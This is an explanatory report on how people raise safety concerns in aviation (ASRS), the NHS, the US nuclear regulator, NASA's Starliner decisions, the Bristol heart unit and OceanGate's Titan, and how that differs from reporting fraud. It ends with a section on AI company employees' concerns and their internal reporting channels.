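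The returned strip proves that the reporter filed on time. If the FAA later finds that they broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the reporter filed within ten days of it, or of when they should have known about it. It excludes crimes, accidents, conduct that shows a lack of competence, and anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also doesn't bind employers, so an airline that hears of the mistake some other way can still discipline the pilot.

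The waiver mainly rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. It gives a pilot who strays from his assigned altitude a strong reason to file, but a mechanic who thinks her airline is skimping on inspections has broken no rule, so she gains only confidentiality and an outside reader. Pilots filed 69 per cent of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026 and mechanics filed 3 per cent, according to NASA's anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

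The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. According to the newsletter, it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, though February fell short of that, and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. Between 2014 and 2023 the analysts issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. Some clearly helped. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway in bad weather. But ASRS has no authority to correct hazards itself, and limited resources have restricted what it can do with reports. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, a news organisation, the system's director, Linda Connell, said that analysts fully processed only 20 per cent of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

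NASA says ASRS contributed to crew resource management and the sterile cockpit rule, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. It is most clearly useful for long-running concerns like the Dulles approach, where one crew's near miss can warn thousands of others, but it cannot help a first officer whose captain is ignoring him during a take-off.

### What a rise in reports means

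Reports to ASRS fell by 39 per cent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet and crews had fewer flights to report on. The number of reports depends on how much work people do, how dangerous it is and how willing they are to report, so a change in the total alone doesn't show which of these changed.

Hospital staff file an incident report when a patient falls, gets the wrong drug or nearly does. Whereas reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System go to NASA, hospital reports normally go to the hospital's own safety staff and managers. They are better placed than NASA's analysts to find out what happened, change how the ward works and tell the nurse who reported it what they did. However, they are also her employers, and if her report criticises a consultant, they may work with him every day.

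If a ward makes 200 errors a year and its staff report a fifth of them, the hospital receives 40 reports. If a new manager stops blaming people the next year, errors fall to 150 and staff report two-fifths of them, the hospital receives 60. It would also receive 60 if staff still reported only a fifth of errors but errors had risen to 300. Edmondson faced the same ambiguity in her study of drug errors.

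To tell the two apart, a hospital can compare reports with something that doesn't depend on willingness to report, such as death rates or a review of patients' charts. It can also look at which kinds of reports are increasing. Staff can hardly leave a broken hip off the record, but they can easily say nothing about a wrong drug that somebody caught in time. If reports of near misses rise while serious injuries stay level, greater openness is the more likely explanation, though a simpler reporting form could have the same effect.

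Companies tend to favour the flattering explanation for a rise in safety reports. The *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* lists a 220 per cent rise in reports to Speak Up, Boeing's confidential channel for safety and quality concerns, among the company's advances in safety culture. Boeing may be right, since it had been encouraging staff to use the channel, but reports would also have increased if workers had found more defects.

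### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's NHS requires its trusts to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, whom staff can approach in confidence when their manager hasn't listened or is the problem. Robert Francis, a barrister who had led the inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, recommended the role in 2015. More than 1,500 guardians now work in NHS bodies, hospices and private providers. They are supposed to get a timely response from the organisation and make sure the person who spoke up hears about it. They can also take a concern to an executive with the authority to close an unsafe ward, which guardians don't have.

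*Every Voice Counts* (2026), the last annual report on the scheme from the National Guardian's Office, gives the number of cases since counting began.

| Financial year | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 |
| 2025/26, first half only | 18,113 |

Growth has since stopped for now. The half-year figure is almost the same as the 18,163 cases in the first half of 2024/25, but the Office changed its recording system in April 2025, which may affect the comparison.

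Most cases don't concern patients directly. In the latest half-year, 17 per cent involved patient safety or the quality of care, 39 per cent staff safety or wellbeing, and 42 per cent colleagues' attitudes and behaviour. One case can fall under several headings, and rudeness can endanger patients if it stops a nurse from asking a question. But treating all 38,158 cases as warnings about patient care would overstate the number of such warnings several times over.

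Cases brought to guardians nearly doubled between 2021/22 and 2024/25, while confidence in speaking up fell in the annual staff survey. More staff may have heard of the guardians and come to trust them, or staff may have had more to complain about. Some may also have gone to a guardian because they had given up on raising concerns with their managers.

Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback in the latest half-year, 74 per cent said they would speak up again. Feedback came from only 29 per cent of cases, and people whose cases went badly may have left or seen no point in replying. In 475 cases, or 2.6 per cent, there were signs that the person had suffered for speaking up. The true share may be higher because retaliation can take months to show.

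The National Guardian's Office trained the guardians and investigated trusts where speaking up seemed to be going wrong. In July 2025 Penny Dash, who had reviewed England's patient safety bodies for the government, recommended handing the Office's work to NHS England and to the organisations that provide care. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Dr Jayne Chidgey-Clark retires from her role as National Guardian* (2025), nobody would replace Chidgey-Clark as National Guardian. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) set the Office's closure for the end of June 2026, and NHS England issued its own guidance for guardians on 1 July. The guardians remain because the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, is supposed to check that local arrangements work. The national scheme that pays for guardians'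 psychological support ends on 31 December 2026, and NHS England expects their employers to provide that support afterwards.

The Health Service Journal (2026) reported experts' warnings that the change would have a "chilling effect" on staff who want to speak up. No figures yet show whether it has. The worry is reasonable, because a guardian whose own chief executive is stalling can no longer turn to an independent national office. But staff confidence was falling by the end of the Office's ten years, so having the Office evidently wasn't enough to maintain it.

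### What managers do with a concern

A guardian can only pass a concern on, so the result depends on the managers who receive it. In *Management responses to staff speaking up in the NHS*, Ghorbankhani, Jones and colleagues (2025) found 25 studies of how managers respond, published between 2005 and 2023. Managers reportedly respond better where the culture is open, leaders listen and the rules for handling a concern are clear, and worse where leaders avoid confrontation or departments follow different policies.

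The evidence on this important question is thin. Twelve of the studies relied on interviews or similar methods, three were surveys, and ten reanalysed existing material. The reviewers didn't assess the studies' quality, which is normal for a review that only maps a field. They report 11 British studies in the abstract but nine in the findings. Most importantly, their study summaries list what helps or hinders staff in speaking up, not what makes managers act. The review gives hospitals sensible advice but doesn't estimate how many concerns managers investigate, reject or forget.

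### A list of people to call

At a large hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, to a patient whose heart tracing showed that it would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists emphatically warned him, but he insisted, and the patient received the drug, which caused a life-threatening heart rhythm. Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025) report in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* that the hospital's investigators concluded the nurses had lacked a clear way to take their concern over the cardiologist's head while there was still time.

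The staff had already been assertive, so assertiveness training would not have helped. The hospital instead drew up a list of senior people, with telephone numbers, whom a nurse could ring in turn until somebody dealt with the problem. The sample list that the researchers published includes the chief medical officer, who would have the standing to overrule a cardiologist. This list is the best suited of the routes discussed here to concerns that need an immediate response.

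A year after the list was introduced, the researchers began surveying the nursing staff. Of the 128 people whose answers they analysed, 89 had at some point feared that a doctor or other clinician could harm a patient, and 48 of those had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that person and their own supervisor. About a quarter of respondents had used the new pathway. Forty-six per cent said it had made them more confident, but 47 per cent weren't sure how to use it.

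Only about 9 per cent of the staff replied, and people who had never heard of the pathway had less reason to reply, so the survey probably overstates how well known it was. The researchers also didn't record how often nurses rang the numbers or what happened when they did, so nobody knows whether the list has ever stopped a dangerous order. The copies posted at nursing stations left out the telephone numbers, which only the supervisors carried. A nurse whose supervisor sided with the doctor would have had to ask that supervisor for the number of someone more senior.

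### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has procedures for employees who think the agency is making a mistake. They can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft still under review. Once the agency has adopted a position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion. A panel studies it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. An older edition of the NRC's rules also allowed appeals and required reasons for the final decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the regulator, reports in its post *Obstruction of Injustice* that filers can choose whether to publish the finished file.

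On paper this is a strong route, because the manager who hears the concern can reverse the decision and the filer gets a reasoned answer, but it has been slow. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator. The NRC approved the owner's requests to extend this to 21 days and then to 62, and one or more NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. The agency's usual target for deciding such a case has been 135 business days, or about six months, so a review on that timetable would end long after the 62 days had passed and could only affect later requests.

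The NRC changed its Differing Views Program in March 2026, under pressure from Congress and the White House to work faster. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now aims to decide differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days and non-concurrences in 11 to 15, down from 59. Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials with non-concurrences, they took 7.5 days on average. Staff start these procedures at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions. That may be because colleagues settle most disagreements informally, or because many people think a formal challenge isn't worth the trouble.

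Faster answers would make the route more useful, particularly in a case like Palo Verde. The riskier change is a screening tool that ranks cases by their importance for safety, with fewer resources going to the less important ones. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, says that many past cases weren't very significant and that the change won't make reviews less thorough. But the filer's disagreement with the agency may be about how dangerous the problem is. Columbia's managers would have given the foam strike a low rank. A case like that could get a high rank only if the person applying the tool didn't already share the agency's view.

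### Formal dissent at NASA

When Linda Ham's team turned down the request for pictures of Columbia's wing, Rocha had no formal route that obliged anyone to hear his reasons. NASA has since created three technical authorities, which SpaceNews lists as the chief engineer, the chief health and medical officer and the office responsible for safety. They sit outside the programmes that build and fly spacecraft, so their judgement doesn't depend on a programme's schedule or budget. Under NASA's rules, anyone involved in a decision can also agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and file a formal dissent, which goes up to the next level of management. Any remaining dissents go to an agency-wide review before a crew flies. Ken Bowersox, who chaired that review in 2024, told reporters that the arrangement "raises the volume" on safety and engineering experts, according to SpacePolicyOnline's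 *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*.

The procedure had its hardest public test that summer. On 5 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft launched for the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew, astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the spacecraft couldn't move forward. It docked after four of the five started working again. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks over whether Starliner could safely bring the astronauts home.

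At the time, officials presented the argument as a sign of health. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said he had been "very hyper-focused lately" on "combating organizational silence". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) reports that every NASA organisation polled at the review on 24 August agreed that Starliner should return empty. It landed in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* reported in early 2025 that NASA's outside safety panel had commended the agency's handling of the mission.

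NASA's investigators, who interviewed 66 people, gave a much worse account in a report released in February 2026. Leaders of the crew programme and of Boeing had seemed ready to bring the astronauts home in Starliner before anyone had resolved the thruster problem. Michael Roberto, a management scholar who studied the Columbia accident with Edmondson, quotes the report at length in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026). One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The investigators described what followed as "organizational silence", DeLoach's phrase. Even the technical authorities felt that the programme undervalued or ignored them, and more senior officials had to step in to get more data analysed before the final decision.

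The Space Review's *We failed them* adds that some staff thought NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's last flight. Meetings about the Boeing spacecraft had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the decision was made at one. Some meetings descended into yelling. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said NASA should have declared a mishap soon after docking, which would have made it clearer who had the authority to decide.

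The two accounts of the summer are compatible. The procedure worked near the top, where officials insisted on more analysis and the review chose the safer option, but it worked less well lower down, where engineers who thought the leaders had made up their minds saw little point in arguing. However, the investigators started their interviews after NASA had rejected the programme's preferred plan, which may have made people readier to criticise it. Their report also refers to "some" and "many" interviewees, so it is hard to tell how widespread the silence was.

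NASA also had an easier choice in 2024 than in 2003, because another company's capsule could bring the astronauts home. Some interviewees suspected that managers who had worked on the shuttle were slow to see this because they had learned their jobs when crews could only return in the spacecraft they had launched in.

The dissent procedure did not stop Starliner from launching with a crew. Thrusters had failed on both of its earlier, uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had suggested that they could get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency had let its desire to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. An independent safety office offers little protection against pressure from a goal that the whole agency shares. The safety panel's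 next annual report, also published in February 2026, named technical authority among the sources of NASA's biggest challenges.

On Starliner's empty flight home, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving only one other to control movement in the same direction. The investigators wrote that losing the second thruster would have killed a crew. That thruster kept working and the capsule landed safely, so the astronauts Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, and the engineers who had argued against sending them home on Starliner would have looked overcautious.

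## How raising a safety concern differs from reporting fraud

The engineers who argued against bringing the astronauts home in Starliner thought their colleagues were about to make a bad decision, but they weren't accusing anyone of a crime. Newspapers often call such people whistleblowers, the same word they use for an accountant who exposes false invoices. Researchers know a good deal about who reports fraud and what happens to them, but those findings apply to safety concerns only where raising a concern is like reporting fraud.

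The usual definition of whistleblowing, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational dissidence* (1985), is disclosure by a present or former member of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control. The disclosure can be made inside or outside the organisation, so a clerk who goes to the company's own auditors is a whistleblower, as is one who goes to a newspaper. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, the great majority of employees who report an illegal or immoral practice tell someone inside.

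Near and Miceli's theory concerns people who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing. Someone can report a danger without believing that anybody has done wrong.

### A clerk and a nurse

Suppose an accounts clerk finds that her manager has approved twelve invoices from a cleaning firm registered at his home address, and that no cleaner has ever come. Suppose also that a theatre nurse has twice seen an old ventilator stop during an operation. It restarted both times, but she thinks that one day it won't.

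| | The clerk | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | The company has lost money | None |
| Evidence | Invoices, bank records, the company register | Two stoppages and her own judgement |
| Who is to blame | The manager, who did it on purpose | Perhaps nobody |
| Who can put it right | Somebody above the manager, or the police | Whoever buys the ventilators |
| Who bears the danger | Nobody is in physical danger | Patients |

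A clerk who reports her manager for stealing doesn't have to predict anything, because the theft has already happened. The manager has probably also left traces of trying to hide it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* analysed 2,402 cases and found that only 11 per cent involved no concealment, while in 39 per cent the culprit had created false paper documents. Such forgeries help an investigator because they are hard to explain as a mistake.

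The nurse has to predict how often the machine will stop and how much that will matter. If she has seen two stoppages in 1,500 operations, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about one in 200 to one in 6,000. How much a stoppage matters depends on how quickly the staff can switch to pumping air by hand. Two engineers could study the same records and honestly disagree about whether to replace the machine, as engineers at Thiokol and Marshall did for years about the O-rings.

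In practice, fraud can be hard to establish too. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The companies almost always settled without admitting anything, so the researchers couldn't tell deliberate deceit from gross negligence or plain error, and they call all the cases frauds for convenience. Still, emails and testimony might in principle have shown what the managers had known and intended, whereas no document could have told the nurse when her ventilator would fail.

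### Why a heeded warning is hard to prove right

If the clerk's company believes her, it can check the bank records to find out whether she was right. According to the ACFE, 72 per cent of the cases that victims referred to law enforcement ended in a conviction.

If the hospital believes the nurse, it replaces the ventilator and no patient is harmed, but probably none would have been harmed that year anyway. Suppose the old machine had a one in ten chance of killing somebody before its planned retirement. Replacing it early would be the right decision, even though nine times in ten it would prevent no death. Nobody can know afterward whether the replacement saved a life, because nobody can observe what would have happened with the old machine.

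A warning about an old ventilator could be vindicated if the hospital took the machine apart and found a cracked valve. People who check a concern may confirm it, while those who only stop the activity usually leave the question open. A check that finds nothing doesn't show that the warning was foolish, since the part may have been about to crack.

A clerk who reports fraud gets proof that she was right when people act on her report, while a nurse who raises a safety concern gets the clearest proof if people ignore her and a patient dies. A manager who judges staff by whether their warnings came true will therefore think best of those he ignored, and may see those he listened to as worriers.

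If the law protected only people whose safety warnings proved correct, almost nobody whose employer had listened would qualify, because the harm would have been prevented. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 avoids this problem by covering a worker's reasonable belief that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

### Mistakes and intent

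A surgeon who marks the wrong leg doesn't mean to, and will usually be glad, perhaps after a moment's irritation, that a nurse told him. Graded scripts such as CUS depend on the listener wanting to know about the mistake.

The same approach would be a mistake for the clerk, because her manager is the thief and telling him she was concerned about the invoices would warn him. Culprits destroyed or withheld paper documents in 19 per cent of ACFE's cases and deleted or withheld electronic ones in 17 per cent. She should take copies and say nothing to her manager.

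Deliberate rule-breaking falls between an ordinary safety concern and fraud. Most of the trainees in Carrillo and colleagues' study had recently seen a professional ignore important safety rules. A surgeon who skips a hand wash because he is late knows that he is breaking a rule but doesn't want to infect anybody. Speaking to him directly is a sensible first step, because he can still wash his hands. If he skips the wash every week and ignores each reminder, his colleagues are reporting something closer to misconduct.

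### Who can fix it

A safety concern should usually go to the person who controls the danger. A first officer needs the captain to stop the take-off, and an outside authority could not help him. Many fraud reports also start inside the organisation, although fraud may seem a matter for police and regulators. In data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 32 per cent of the whistleblowers who chose to tell a person directly went first to their own supervisor, more than went to anyone else.

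In the cases studied by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the employer is normally the victim, so it has a financial reason to listen to employees who report fraud. Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about a quarter of the cases.

Dyck and colleagues studied frauds that companies themselves had allegedly committed, usually against their investors or the government. The people running a company may already know about such a fraud. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, more than any other group. Journalists and regulators outside finance each exposed 13 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, exposed only 7 per cent.

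People take a concern outside their organization when the person they would report it to benefits from the practice, which can happen with a danger as easily as with a fraud. A hospital manager, for example, has little to gain from a broken ventilator, but the head of a company with only one product has a great deal to lose by agreeing that it is dangerous.

### What the speaker stands to lose or gain

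Some people who raise safety concerns are in danger themselves. A first officer who doesn't voice a doubt may die as a result. Nurses and engineers on the ground don't face that danger, so they have less incentive to overcome the discomfort of speaking up. No study compares the two groups directly. Nearly every crew in the cockpit transcripts gave some warning, which suggests that sharing the danger makes people more likely to speak up, but the dangers those crews faced had also become hard to miss.

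People who know about fraud face a different kind of risk. An employee who helped to book false sales may be prosecuted, and Dyck and colleagues think that avoiding prosecution was a more important benefit to many whistleblowers than any reward.

Some rewards for reporting fraud are large, however. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in a sample studied by Dyck and colleagues received $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where much of the money comes from the government, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds studied, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap persisted when the researchers allowed for other differences between industries. They take it as evidence that money encourages people to come forward, which seems right, though healthcare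 staff may also find false bills easier to spot than false accounts.

People who report fraud can sometimes receive a share of the money recovered, but there is no such money to share when a hospital heeds a nurse's safety warning. An employer could pay for each warning, but this would encourage staff to submit unnecessary ones. Rewards for safety reports exist mainly where someone has also broken the law. A 2015 American law, for example, lets the road safety regulator pay car industry employees who report hidden defects, but the money comes from the penalties the company pays.

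Exposing fraud can seriously damage an employee's career. Dyck and colleagues found that in 45 per cent of the cases employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82 per cent alleged that their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or substantially changed their duties. These claims come from disputes that reached the newspapers, so the share is probably much lower among everyone who reports a suspicion at work. The researchers also found no sign that the legal protection introduced in the United States after the Enron scandal had led more employees to come forward.

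Anonymity is much less use for an in-the-moment concern, since the surgeon can see who is speaking.

### Stephen Bolsin and the Bristol heart unit

Many people think the distinction no longer holds in serious cases, because a safety concern that managers ignore for long enough becomes a complaint about the managers. The best-known British example is children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, arrived there in September 1988 and soon worried that operations took too long and kept children on the heart-lung machine longer than he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London.

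*The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, from the later public inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary, records who told whom. In 1989 Bolsin went to Cedric Prys-Roberts, the professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep a record. In the summer of 1990 Bolsin spoke to Brian Williams, chair of the anaesthetists' division, who later said that Bolsin had no data at the time.

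The hospital's own annual report for 1989/90 put the death rate for open-heart surgery on babies under one at 37.5 per cent, against 18.8 per cent nationally. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, blamed a small number of complex operations, and the numbers were small enough to make that hard to dismiss. A unit that operated on 20 babies a year, each facing the national risk, would expect about four deaths, but through bad luck alone it would have seven or more in roughly one year out of 15. If it had seven a year for five years, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but 35 babies would have died by then. A single forged invoice can prove a fraud, but it may take patients' deaths to prove that a surgical unit is dangerous.

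On 7 August 1990 Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, who ran the hospital's health district and later the trust. He complained about what he saw as a misleading statement in the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. He also wrote that mortality for babies under one was "one of the highest in the country, and the problem should be addressed". Roylance and the chairman of the hospital's medical committee, who had a copy, both took the letter to be about the application rather than a request to investigate the surgery. Roylance telephoned Bolsin about the application.

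Bolsin said that Wisheart then called him in and rebuked him for taking the figures to outsiders, but Wisheart said no such meeting took place. Williams recalled that Wisheart had been annoyed about the letter, which Wisheart did not remember. The inquiry records in *Concerns 1990* that Bolsin agreed his memory for dates and details was not always reliable, so nobody can settle which account is right.

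Over the next two years Bolsin told several more senior people. By his account, one advised him to "keep his head down". He and a colleague, Andrew Black, began collecting figures on the surgeons' operations, and Black recalled Bolsin arguing that telling the surgeons would get in the way. Collecting evidence without telling the people involved is how one investigates a suspected fraud, and it probably lost Bolsin some goodwill. According to Williams, nobody supported the way Bolsin had raised the issue, although everyone supported his efforts to get proper data.

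Officials outside the hospital didn't connect a warning about Bristol's unit with its death rates. In 1986 a Welsh professor wrote that the unit was regarded as "at the bottom of the UK league for quality". Norman Halliday, the medical secretary of the group that oversaw such units, said he couldn't take this further because no evidence came with it. He received the unit's death rates in 1992, but said that figures in isolation were of no particular value because nobody had told him there was a problem.

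The deaths continued. In January 1995, Bolsin argued at a meeting against operating on a toddler, Joshua Loveday. The other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, operated the next day, and the boy died. In its *Final Report*, the inquiry estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies under one had died after open-heart surgery than in a typical English unit, and found that the mix of cases couldn't explain the difference.

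### David Lochridge and the Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, sold places on dives to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. The submersible's hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

More than five years earlier, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had inspected the first Titan as it passed from the engineers to his own team. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes what followed. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and said that nobody should use the submersible in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day, in a two-hour meeting with Rush and other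 managers, he argued for more testing of the hull. Rush was planning to test it with people inside, at the depth of the Titanic, while Lochridge wanted rigorous pressure tests first. OceanGate fired him on 23 January, saying that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull.

In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, under a law that protects seafarers who report safety problems. The complaint had to be about retaliation, so OSHA had to determine why OceanGate had dismissed him, while the safety of the hull was a matter for the Coast Guard. OSHA says it referred his safety allegations to the Coast Guard, according to WCMY, a radio station's news site. An OSHA investigator did e-mail the Coast Guard about the case, but the message never reached the intended officer.

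OceanGate sued Lochridge in June, accusing him of sharing confidential information with OSHA. The investigator saw the lawsuit as a warning sign, but he had a backlog of cases and never started the investigation. Lochridge, worn out by the legal fight, withdrew his complaint on 13 December 2018. The day before, Rush had taken the hull down to 3,939 metres alone and returned. OceanGate announced that the dive had "completely" validated its engineering. Anyone comparing the two men's predictions that week would have thought Lochridge had been wrong.

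In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined a deep dive in Titan and heard cracks like gunshots from one part of the hull. That spring OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve the Titanic expedition, and Rush agreed to more test dives. On 29 May a pilot preparing for a test dive shone a light behind the lining and saw a crack in the carbon fibre, which turned out to be about four feet long. When a warning is heeded, there is usually no proof that it was right, but this refusal led to a check that found the damage. OceanGate fired the director of engineering in July. He said Rush told him that board members thought he should have known the hull was compromised.

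OceanGate retired that hull and built another, so the submersible that imploded was not the one Lochridge had inspected, and his 26 items can't explain its failure. But the company kept its way of working. The Coast Guard blamed inadequate design and testing, and also named the threat of dismissal as a primary cause because it discouraged staff from raising safety concerns.

### When a concern becomes an allegation

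Stockton Rush was on board when the Titan submersible imploded, so he presumably believed in it, whereas people who commit fraud don't usually risk their own lives in the process. The Bristol inquiry into children's heart surgery similarly called its subject "not an account of bad people". David Lochridge, who raised concerns about Titan, and Stephen Bolsin, who raised concerns at Bristol, are still routinely described as whistleblowers, with some justification, which suggests that whistleblowing doesn't have to involve bad people.

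In each case, somebody could at some point have reported a completed act instead of a possible harm. At OceanGate, that point came on 24 June 2019, when the chief operating officer wrote to customers who had paid for places that year and blamed the cancelled expedition on the withdrawal of the support ship. He didn't mention the crack, and he told those who wanted refunds that the company couldn't consider them yet. A former trainee pilot told the Coast Guard that employees had instructions to keep the crack secret. An employee could have exposed the fraud by showing a customer a photograph of the crack, which would have revealed what the company knew and hadn't told the people who had paid. He wouldn't have had to estimate when a hull would fail.

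Bristol is harder to date, partly because Bolsin's first letter already contained both an allegation of wrongdoing and a safety concern. He questioned the truth of the trust application and raised the risk to babies in a remark about mortality. Roylance answered only the complaint about the application. Similarly, OSHA could investigate a dismissal, but the question about the hull was not followed up. In both cases the allegation of wrongdoing drew attention away from the danger, which suggests that someone with both to report should put them in separate letters.

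In June 1992 an official asked Roylance about the worries of a parent whose child was about to have surgery and who had read articles in *Private Eye* criticising the unit. Wisheart drafted the reply, which indicated that Bristol's results were good. The hospital's own table put the death rate for babies under one at 30 per cent in 1991, compared with 15.8 per cent nationally the year before. He may have been sincere, since the unit's rate for 1990 had been only 12.8 per cent and its surgeons expected to improve with practice. But someone could investigate whether the reply was fair to the parent without forecasting any child's chances, because it was something the hospital had already done.

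Ignoring a warning is not misconduct by itself. Marshall's managers rejected Boisjoly's advice openly and gave him reasons. They made a terrible decision, but he could not have accused them of lying to him. Misconduct is clearest when someone who knows of a danger misleads the people exposed to it. Carrying on despite the evidence can also become misconduct, but deciding when takes expert judgement, and experts may disagree. In 1998 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck off Wisheart and Roylance. Three years later the inquiry put more weight on poor organisation and on a "club culture" that left too much power with a few people.

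### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Staff stay silent when they expect no action (safety surveys) | Probably, since a clerk who expects a cover-up has the same reason to keep quiet |
| Gentle, escalating challenges give a colleague room to correct himself (safety training) | No, because they give a thief time to destroy records |
| Cash rewards bring employees forward (fraud) | Only where somebody has broken the law and will pay for it |
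| Named whistleblowers often report losing their jobs or duties (fraud) | To long-running concerns that threaten the employer, but not to a remark across an operating table |
| Formal protection had no visible effect on reporting (fraud) | As a reason for caution about relying on legal protection alone |

There is reasonably good evidence that people who raise safety concerns, like those who report fraud, face retaliation. Roger Kline, a research fellow at Middlesex University, notes that NHS inquiries over several decades, including Bristol's, found that staff who raised concerns went unheard and that some suffered for it. Lochridge lost his job and then faced a lawsuit. But these cases went badly enough for somebody to investigate, so they provide little evidence about ordinary ones, such as when a nurse mentions a faulty machine and somebody replaces it.

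Leong and Martin write in *What can the NHS do to help staff speak up about concerns?* that improvements modelled only on high-profile whistleblowing cases won't deal with the more ordinary problems that keep people quiet. A hotline and a ban on retaliation would have helped Lochridge if somebody had answered, but they would do nothing for a nurse on the Dutch surgical ward who left the morning meeting unsure what the team had decided. Leong and Martin also agree that the categories overlap, because concerns about safety, quality and behaviour often arrive together. Human resources departments therefore need to be able to respond to them properly. If a department handles every concern as a disciplinary case, it will spend its time establishing who did what while the ventilator may still be in use.

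## Which findings apply to AI companies

Many people who build the most advanced AI systems, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think those systems could become dangerous. Their worries range from a flaw in one test, much like an engineer's worry about one part, to the pace of the whole industry. Nobody appears to have published recordings of their meetings or staged errors to see whether they speak up, so outsiders rely on interviews, open letters, resignations, leaks and lawsuits.

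### What staff have told outsiders

In 2024 the company Gladstone AI finished a report for the US State Department after talking to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of the worries staff had shared in private. One person thought their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another doubted that their lab could contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. According to Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

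Nurses and pilots rarely say they stay silent to preserve their influence. A nurse who avoids an argument with a surgeon knows she is protecting herself, but a researcher at an AI company who keeps quiet to stay influential can believe that silence is better for safety. That may sometimes be true, but the researcher risks waiting indefinitely for the right moment to use that influence.

AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports people at AI companies who want to raise concerns. Current and former employees have told its staff that many colleagues don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected that using the system would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. These remarks show that some employees distrust their company's system but not how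 many do, and people who talk to a whistleblowing nonprofit probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

The initiative has also documented six named cases and 16 anonymous ones, chosen from more than 70. Most of the named cases come from the wider technology industry. For example, Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's internal research on the harm its products did, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000, but he is still unemployed. In all six cases, people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found that the company changed something afterwards.

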